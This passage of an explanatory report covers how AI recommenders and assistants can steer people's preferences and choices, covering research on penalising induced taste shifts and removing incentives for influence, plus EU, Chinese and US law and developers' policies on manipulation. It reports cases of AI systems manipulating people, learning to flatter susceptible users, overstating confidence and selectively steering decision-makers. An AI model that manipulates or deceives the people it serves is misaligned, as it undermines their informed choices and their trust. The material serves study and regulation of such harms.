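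They also report that a person's fixed point before steering predicts how susceptible they are, with a correlation of −0.60 and a slope of −0.86. This correlation accounts for 36 per cent of the variation between people. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting value, part of the link is automatic, because someone whose starting value comes out too low by chance will tend to show a larger rise. The slope would be −1 if the values before and after steering were unrelated. An auditor could use a reliable prediction to protect vulnerable people, but a seller could also use it to find them.

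The work may come from a workshop or side event at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, rather than from the main conference. Its page on the ICML site doesn't list a track, and the page's URL has a different format from those of the main-conference posters in Hugging Face's *icml 2026*, a community list of the papers. Review for workshops and side events is usually lighter.

George and colleagues call their audit deployable, but their published abstract gives no false-alarm rate and describes only the two laboratory tasks. False alarms could easily outnumber real cases. If a controller had steered 100 of a platform's 10,000 users, and the audit flagged 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 80 people correctly and 495 wrongly. Comparing the platform's average with a reference group would avoid much of this problem if the controller steers most users. But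 the auditor would still need a reference group that nobody had steered, and a shop has no obvious equivalent of an unrewarded pick. A customer's habits may also change because prices fell or a product improved.

### Penalising changes in taste

Developers can also try to prevent steering during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, start from records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. They train a human model on these records to infer people's tastes and predict how those tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. A new recommender then trains on the human model with this objective, in simplified notation:

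score = r(current tastes) + ν₁ × r(initial tastes) + ν₂ × r(natural tastes)

Each r measures how much the person would value the chosen item given those tastes, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. "Natural" tastes are the ones the person would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. A recommender that changes people's tastes scores higher under the new tastes but lower under the other two.

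In the example of the 30-round news site, the table scores each article by the reader's chance of clicking on it, with both weights at 1. A random recommender would show her about ten articles on B in the first 20 rounds, so her natural interest in B rises after that.

| Scored by | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 18 | 22 |
| Initial tastes | 18 | 12 |
| Natural tastes | 18 | 17 |
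| Total | 54 | 51 |

The penalty makes the site show A instead of B. In a session of 33 rounds or more, however, the penalised site would do better by showing A for 20 rounds and then switching to B. By then the random recommender would have changed her taste too, so the objective counts much of the change as natural.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. An ordinary reinforcement-learning recommender scored 7.49 by users' current tastes but −0.08 by their initial tastes. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, so engagement fell by about 30 per cent, but the recommender chose items that users would have valued from the start. The results were similar when the recommender trained on the learned human model instead of the simulated users themselves. The human model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, but still ranked it below the penalised one.

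The researchers set up the simulation so that changing people's tastes would improve the recommender's results, which is not true of every real platform. The method also requires a correct account of how choices reveal tastes. It still worked with one wrong account in the simulation, but real people may differ from the model in more ways.

The notion of natural tastes is the weakest part. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the tastes of someone who could see and consider everything available, but they approximate these with random recommendations. A random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains, so if nine in ten videos are about football, "natural" tastes will be those of someone who has watched a lot of football. The penalty can also discourage welcome changes, such as a growing love of the piano, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 comparison of objectives.

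Later researchers have tried other ways to predict changes in taste. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes three models that Curmei and colleagues drew from psychology and a causal model that Wang and colleagues learned from data. The causal model mainly covers changes with outside causes, so it doesn't directly estimate how recommendations change taste, which the penalty depends on.

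### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach leaves people's tastes out of the calculation of what influence is worth. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply it to anything that is easy to manipulate and hard to set a goal for, which they call "delicate". Their objective counts only the direct path from a recommendation to a click, not the one that runs through changes in the reader's tastes. In simplified notation, the value of an action a is

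value(a) = R(a, Z₀)

where R is the total reward and Z₀ is the delicate part of the world as it would have been if the system had taken some default action. If the news site holds the reader's tastes at their starting values, showing A is worth 18 clicks and showing B is worth 12. It shows A however long the session lasts, because converting her no longer earns anything.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path would bring 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary learner pushes him. If the objective treats the person as still on the path whatever the robot does, the robot gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path. If he falls in by accident, though, the robot takes the short path. A recommender built this way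 wouldn't try to turn a reader into a conspiracy theorist, but if she became one for other reasons, it would recommend conspiracy theories to her.

To use the method, developers have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They also need an estimate of Z₀, for which they suggest three options:

- simulate a policy they trust, such as random recommendations
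- use a rule for how tastes usually change
- freeze tastes at their present values

Experiments can't measure the direct path separately over more than one step, so developers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. The method also assumes that tastes are "stable", meaning that a system with no incentive to change them is unlikely to do damage by accident.

Their own experiment shows why stability matters. They used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which readers become more interested in whatever they see. The new objective slowed the drift in readers' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The objective didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it added less than 15 per cent to training time. Rotating learners between environments, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased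 it, because the recommender became more accurate and showed readers their favourite topics more often.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome, in the paper's formal sense, only if a causal path runs from the system's decision through the outcome to its reward. Removing that path rules out intended influence, but the reader's tastes may still change as a side effect. The penalty of Carroll and colleagues applies to such side effects too, including harmless ones. These papers give no evidence from real users for either method.

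### Safeguards in design

A rule that signals must be truthful would stop the loan algorithm from reporting 0.94 when it estimates 0.8. It would also rule out the overstated confidence that made people's answers more accurate. But it would do little about the bookshop's chatbot, which rarely made outright false claims, or about the prosecutor who chooses his tests and reports every result. Even an algorithm that gives only truthful advice can learn how a judge responds to it. A stricter rule could require the assistant to show every shopper both return estimates and the same list of features. That would prevent most selection, though the order of the list could still sway people.

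Disclosing the machine's aim helps the judge in the prosecutor example, but warnings and labels had little effect in the bookshop experiment. The labels marked the sponsored books but didn't point out the unfair remarks about the others. A notice such as "this assistant may play down books we don't earn from" might work better, but the experiment didn't test one. Disclosure also doesn't stop influence that works even on people who know about it.

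The same experiment supports separating the adviser from the seller's interests, since shoppers chose sponsored books far less often with the neutral chatbot than with the persuasive one. A shop could go further and keep sponsorship and profit margins out of both the recommender's data and its reward. An auditor could then mark random items as sponsored in the shop's records and check that the recommendations stay the same. These measures wouldn't prevent steering that a system learns because it brings clicks or approval, as with the news site, which has no sponsor but still gains by changing its reader.

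Signals that prompt thought without naming an action leave more of the decision to the person. They worked well for expert chess players, but the AI's objective matched the players', so the result doesn't show how such signals work when the objectives differ. A lender could steer its officers by choosing which applications to flag. Suppose an officer studies flagged applications closely and skims the rest, and finds a reason to refuse 20 per cent of those she studies and 5 per cent of those she skims. Flagging one group's applications would make her refuse that group four times as often, even if the lender told her nothing false and recommended nothing. The lender could measure this effect by flagging some applications at random.

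## What do laws and developers' policies require?

A law against false statements wouldn't stop a lender from steering its officers by flagging certain applications, because the lender tells no lies. The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, goes further by banning some manipulative AI systems (Article 5(1)(a)) and some that exploit vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)), and by requiring human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk (Article 14).

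### The ban on manipulation, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions hold together:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made.
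4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets each condition. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

The first condition covers developers and the organisations that use their systems. The Act exempts research done before a product's release and systems built only for science, so Dezfouli and colleagues could still steer volunteers with timed rewards. The pre-release exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, such as a shop trying out a persuasive assistant on its customers.

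The Commission counts as "subliminal" both images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or personal weaknesses, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. A technique can count even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it, so the Act doesn't follow the philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence.

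The Commission says a system can manipulate "purposefully" even if nobody meant it to, although the word seems to require intent. Its example is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn better human feedback. On this reading, the condition could cover chatbots like those of Williams and colleagues, which learned to tell susceptible users what they wanted to hear. It wouldn't cover manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the developer has taken suitable precautions, but the Commission gives no test for telling incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. The Commission also wants the bans read narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines. A court that did so might give "purposefully" a stricter meaning.

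The Commission's interpretation of material distortion draws on EU consumer law. An authority needn't prove that anyone's decision changed, only that the technique was likely to impair the decision of an average member of the targeted group. If the system tailors its influence to individuals, the authority can consider the effect on a particular person instead. This matters for a system that sways a susceptible 2 per cent of users but not the average user.

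The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Hardly anyone who uses an adaptive recommender knows how it might affect their behaviour. Taken literally, the standard would make most of these users' choices uninformed, so its practical effect depends heavily on how strictly authorities apply it.

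Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The Commission considers the harm's severity, duration and reversibility, as well as how many people are affected and how vulnerable they are. Its guidelines are hard to apply to small losses spread over many people. If an assistant led a million shoppers to overpay by €5 each, the number of people affected would point towards significant harm, but the Commission also says that the effect on each individual should be material, and a €5 loss is not material.

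Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The patient with dementia would be in the protected group. A lonely adult who talks to a companion chatbot wouldn't, because the Commission regards loneliness as something anyone can experience. Article 5(1)(a) might still apply in that case.

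### True statements and timed rewards

It is hard to say whether the shop assistant that sells the more expensive headphones with a true remark about aeroplane noise meets the technique condition. EU judges have held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision, and the assistant's selection of facts resembles misdirection. The Commission also describes lawful persuasion as explaining the system's objectives, which this assistant doesn't do. But according to the Act's preamble, ordinary commercial practices such as advertising aren't manipulative in themselves, and salespeople have always praised what they want to sell. The guidelines don't settle whether hiding the objective is enough to meet the condition.

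The question hardly matters for headphones, because paying somewhat more for a good pair isn't significant harm, but it would matter if the same method led someone to put their savings into an unsuitable investment.

A covert reward schedule meets the technique condition more easily because it exploits how people learn and they can't see it operating. Under Article 5(1)(b), the Commission gives the close example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and personalises unpredictable rewards to make play compulsive. In its view, this exploits children's limited self-control, and it lists harms ranging from lost sleep to poor school results. It gives no equally direct example of a shopping app that times discounts for adults.

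The table applies the conditions to five cases. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Case | Technique | Material distortion | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sells dearer headphones with true remarks | Unclear | Likely | No | Not banned |
| Assistant moves savings into an unsuitable investment with true remarks | Unclear | Likely | Likely | Unclear |
| Laboratory controller times rewards for two squares | Likely | Likely | No | Not banned, and exempt as research |
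| Shopping app times discounts to make adults buy compulsively | Likely | Likely | Depends on debts and distress | Unclear |
| Game times rewards to make children play compulsively | Not needed under 5(1)(b) | Likely | Likely | Banned |

The harm condition also allows some covert steering that helps people. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and the ban doesn't apply because temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. Philosophers who think helpful manipulation still wrongs its target would find this too permissive.

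### Fines without cases

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone can complain to a national authority.

A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. The timetable in *Article 113* partly explains this. The Act's penalties have applied since August 2025, but its chapter on market surveillance did not apply until the general application date, 2 August 2026. The lack of cases in the first year is therefore weak evidence of how companies behaved. Authorities may also lack access to the company data they need for an audit.

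### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 takes a different approach and protects the person who checks the machine. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
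- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

The loan algorithm that reports 0.94 when it estimates 0.8 fits badly with this list, because its designers intend the loan officer to misread the number as the probability of repayment. But an algorithm could meet every item on the list and still steer the officer through the applications it flags. He would understand the scores, know about automation bias and have a working stop button, but never think to ask why he was studying one group's files more closely.

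The provision on automation bias requires developers to enable people to be aware of the bias, but not to show that people rely on the machine less. Awareness may do little to reduce overreliance. The chess players with a help button knew they were using it too much and used it more anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on developers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A rushed loan officer, for example, may rely too much on the software even if he has read a warning in its manual. The analysis also describes the awareness requirement as difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether training materials mention the bias more easily than whether users are aware of it.

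The duty doesn't yet apply. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it and the other main requirements for high-risk systems.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight, high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

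Credit assessment belongs to the stand-alone group, according to the National Law Review, so Article 14 won't apply to the loan officer's system until December 2027. The product group includes medical devices. Shopping assistants and news recommenders generally fall outside both groups, so Article 14 won't cover them.

The preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. The law also weakens a related duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

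### Rules for shops and platforms

Steering that doesn't cause significant harm can still break other EU laws, such as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. The directive fits the bookshop's chatbot better, because the shop's customers stood to lose a few dollars at most.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using "dark patterns", interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. The ban doesn't apply to practices that the consumer directive or data protection law already covers. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because its blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified. The blue tick was a fixed design that looked the same to everyone. A dark pattern that a controller adjusts for each user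 would be harder to prove from screenshots.

Under Article 27, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. The news site from the earlier example could comply by stating that it ranks articles by expected clicks over a session. This would be true, but few readers would infer that the site might change their interests to get those clicks. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data. For users who choose that version, this removes much of what a personalised controller needs. The largest platforms must also assess the systemic risks that their recommenders create.

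The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation in consumer services. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the plan creates no duties yet.

### China and the United States

China's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services cover chatbots that imitate a personality and engage users emotionally. The December 2025 draft by the Cyberspace Administration of China prohibited providers from using algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. It also prohibited them from making psychological control or dependence a design goal. The clause on unreasonable decisions was stricter than the EU's ban in having no separate test of significant harm.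 But the draft applied to a narrower class of systems, and would not have covered an ordinary list of products ranked to influence shoppers.

The United States relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair commercial practices whether or not they involve AI. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. An assistant that is presented as neutral but promotes the most profitable product could be deceptive under this test, even if it makes no false claim about any product.

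A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the losses of the million shoppers who each overpay by a few dollars could count. The agency has also used its powers against manipulative interfaces. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancellation difficult. That case concerned screens and buttons, and it leaves open how the same law would treat a conversation that differs for every customer.

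### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers' safety policies set limits on manipulation, but they address much larger harms than a bad purchase. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the capabilities that trigger extra precautions. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm on a large scale. The shifts in opinions and small investments that Akbulut and colleagues measured at the company are far below this threshold.

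OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had listed it as one of four tracked categories of risk. The company said persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, and that it would address the problem through rules on model behaviour and use, and by investigating misuse. Its October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

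A capability threshold requires the developer to test a model and add safeguards if the model exceeds it. A usage rule applies when customers use the model, and makes them responsible for following it. It helps only if the developer notices a violation or the model refuses to take part. The bookshop experiment gives little reason to count on refusal, since the models followed instructions to persuade shoppers.

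EU law has narrowed the difference between the two companies. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice on how to comply lists harmful manipulation as one of them. OpenAI and Google have both signed the code. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant developers have signed it, and the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation for European regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion.
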